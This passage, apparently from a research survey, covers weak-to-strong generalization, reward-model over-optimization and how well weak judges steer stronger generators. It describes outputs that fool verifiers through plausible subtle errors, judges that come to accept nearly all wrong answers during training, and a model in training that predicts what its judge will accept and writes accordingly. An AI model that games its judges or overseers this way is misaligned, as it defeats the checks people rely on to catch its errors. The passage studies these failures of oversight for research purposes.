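These experiments used little search. For the 70-billion-parameter models, the program wrote four continuations at a time and kept two. That amount of search is probably on the rising part of Gao's curve, and the paper warns that stronger steering may lead to over-optimization. The results therefore show that a weak guide can improve a strong generator, but not how much stronger the steering could get before quality fell.

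### A strong model that learns from weak labels

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested what happens when a strong model learns from a weak one. People may be unable to judge the work of future AI systems reliably, so the researchers used a weak model as a stand-in for the human supervisor. A small model learned a task from correct labels and then labeled new examples, making some mistakes. A large model learned from those labels, and another copy of the large model learned from correct labels for comparison.

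The main measure is the share of the performance gap that the student recovers:

(student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

If the supervisor is right 60% of the time, the student 70% and the copy trained on correct labels 80%, the student has recovered half the gap. A student that reproduced its supervisor's answers would recover none of it.

Students nearly always beat their supervisors, but the margin varied widely by task. On 22 language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when it learned from a GPT-2-level model. On chess puzzles, students recovered almost none of the gap when they learned from the weakest supervisors, and larger students recovered a smaller share than smaller ones. When predicting which of two ChatGPT replies people prefer, students typically recovered about 10% of the gap.

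The last result is the most relevant to steering because a model that predicts preferences is a reward model. If a strong student could reliably become more accurate than the weak labels it was trained on, it could replace the weak judge that steers the generator. But in the example above, recovering 10% of the gap would raise a judge's accuracy only from 60% to 62%. Burns and colleagues also did not optimize anything against their students. They measured accuracy on ordinary pairs of replies, and the results of Raychev and colleagues show that this is an unreliable guide to how a judge performs under optimization.

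On the language tasks, it helped a lot to add a training term that rewards the student for confidence in its own predictions, even where they contradict the weak labels. With the largest gap between the models, this term raised the share recovered from about 25% to nearly 80%.

### When the student copies its teacher's mistakes

With unlimited training data, a large enough student should reproduce its teacher exactly, including the errors. Burns and colleagues saw early signs of this when the student was much larger than its teacher. The student's true accuracy often rose at first, then fell before it had gone through the training data once. On the language tasks, stopping at peak accuracy would have recovered another 15 percentage points of the performance gap, but finding the peak requires correct labels. Yet larger students agreed with their teachers' errors less often than smaller students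 did, despite having more capacity to imitate those errors.

Recent theory offers several explanations for how a student can outperform its teacher, mostly in models simple enough to solve. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) considers a student with exactly its teacher's capacity, so any improvement can't come from greater size. The student fits a linear model to a limited number of the teacher's labels. With m examples, it can adjust its parameters in only m independent directions, so it can't copy the teacher completely, and what it fails to copy can include some of the teacher's error.

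How much a student can gain depends on the kind of error. For linear regression, *What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026) finds that the student can filter out noise in the parts of the task that the teacher learned badly, but inherits the teacher's precision on the parts that it does learn from the teacher. It also finds that if the teacher can't represent a feature, this limits the student too, even where the student could have learned the feature from correct labels. Oliveira and Paquette (2026), in *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, find that in a favourable case the student's error scales as the square of the teacher's, so cutting the teacher's error to a tenth would cut the student's to about a hundredth. They also find conditions under which the student doesn't improve on its teacher at all.

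In *From Linear to Nonlinear*, Oh, Song and Yun (2025) analyse a flexible image network trained on labels from a simpler one. When data are plentiful, the student corrects wrong labels early in training, but further training can make it worse. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) also advises against excessive training, and its bounds on the student's performance depend on the weak model's accuracy and calibration.

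A student that disagrees with its teacher may be improving on it. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2025) relates the student's expected advantage to its expected disagreement with the teacher, and gives a condition under which a larger student helps. The disagreement has to come from dropping the teacher's idiosyncrasies, since a student that disagreed at random would be worse.

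### How far guided decoding resembles weak-to-strong oversight

Guided decoding, which steers a frozen generator as it writes, shares a basic problem with training on a weak judge's scores. In both, the judge learns from one set of outputs and then scores others, and optimization favours those it overrates. Gao and colleagues measured a rise and fall in gold scores under both best-of-n, which leaves the generator unchanged, and reinforcement learning, which updates it. When they plotted gold scores against proxy scores instead of KL divergence, the two methods looked fairly similar.

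Learning from weak labels is less like guided decoding than the shared vocabulary suggests, because a student averages out random errors while a search selects outputs that benefit from them. Suppose a judge's scores contain independent errors with a standard deviation of 1. A student that averages 1,000 scores is left with a typical error of about 0.03, but the same judge overrates the winner of the earlier best-of-1,000 search by 3.2. Random errors that hardly affect a student can therefore ruin a search, while systematic errors are a problem for both.

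A student can use what it learned in earlier training to reject a wrong label, but a frozen generator's knowledge enters only through p(x), which counts for less as the guidance strength rises. Lowering the guidance strength is the nearest equivalent to the confidence term that Burns and colleagues added, because both give the strong model more weight.

Guided decoding often uses the judge's gradients as well as its scores, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning uses only a score for each answer. A judge with wrong gradients might therefore work well enough in reinforcement learning but fail in gradient-guided decoding.

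In other respects, guided decoding is milder than training. The generator doesn't learn during decoding, so a mistake that fools the judge on one prompt is no more likely on the next. Training makes such mistakes more common. In one of Wang's runs, a 1-billion-parameter judge accepted 62% of the generator's answers on held-out problems at the start and nearly all of them by the end, while the share of correct answers fell from 33% to 2%.

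A frozen generator also has no model of the classifier, whereas an advanced model in training might predict what its judge will accept and write accordingly. Gao and colleagues did not think their own models could do this, and warned that their curves might stop holding once models could. Steering a frozen generator can't show what would happen then. Burns and colleagues mention a related weakness of their own set-up. A future model will probably understand very well how people judge things, which makes a human supervisor's errors easier to imitate than a small model's. They add that their students had read human-level text before the experiment, so the knowledge the students needed was unusually easy to bring out.

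Guided decoding therefore falls between the worst and best cases for weak-to-strong oversight. A classifier that isn't fooled by it could still fail as a training signal, and one that is easily fooled by gradients might still rank a few candidates well.

### Is a stronger generator safer to steer?

The worked example from the theory can represent both sides of this argument. In that example, the guidance strength at which fooling outputs overtook genuine ones depended on how common each kind was and how highly the classifier scored it. A new generator changes only how common each kind is. The two cases below both assume that genuine outputs become five times as common, but they differ in how common fooling outputs become.

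| Generator | Genuine outputs | Fooling outputs | Strength at which fooling outputs take over |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 10% | 0.1% | 21.6 |
| Stronger, rarely writes nonsense | 50% | 0.001% | 50.8 |
| Stronger, writes plausible errors | 50% | 1% | 18.4 |

If nonsense fools the classifier, such as a page of dashes or one word repeated forty times, a stronger generator should be much safer, because it gives such text very little probability and more of its ordinary outputs already have the wanted quality. A gradient search that gives little weight to the generator's probability, p(x), can still bypass this protection.

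If a judge tends to miss subtle mistakes in fluent text, a stronger generator may produce more of the text that fools it. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested this on ordinary outputs in *Variation in Verification*, using 15 models as both generators and verifiers on mathematics, knowledge and reasoning problems. As generators became stronger, verifiers caught a substantially smaller share of their errors and recognized correct answers only slightly more often. When GPT-4o filtered the answers, the performance gap between the Gemma 2 models with 9 and 27 billion parameters shrank by about three quarters, because filtering helped the weaker generator more.

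Wang's data show the same thing on a smaller scale. Before any training, all four judges that scored both generators accepted wrong answers from the larger generator more often than from the smaller one. With the threshold set to accept 80% of each generator's correct answers, the 7-billion-parameter judge accepted 22% of the larger generator's wrong answers and 16% of the smaller one's.

A stronger generator also makes fewer errors, so a lower detection rate does not necessarily mean more undetected errors. If a weak generator is wrong 50% of the time and its judge catches 80% of the errors, 10% of its outputs are undetected errors. If a stronger generator is wrong 20% of the time and its judge catches 50% of the errors, the figure is also 10%. Similar effects may have roughly cancelled out for Gao and colleagues' two generators, since the larger one gave better answers and exploited the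 proxy to about the same degree.

Deng and Raffel ran the closest test for steering by token reweighting. One small reward model reduced measured toxicity by similar amounts in LLaMA models of 7 to 65 billion parameters. But a generator has few ways to be toxic and look harmless, because a sentence usually has to contain something visibly offensive to count as toxic. A wrong solution to a math problem can more easily look right. In one of Wang's examples, the 1.5-billion-parameter generator worked out that three children drew 5, 8 and 28 pictures, then added them up to 31 instead of 41. Every other step was right, and the 7-billion-parameter judge accepted the answer.
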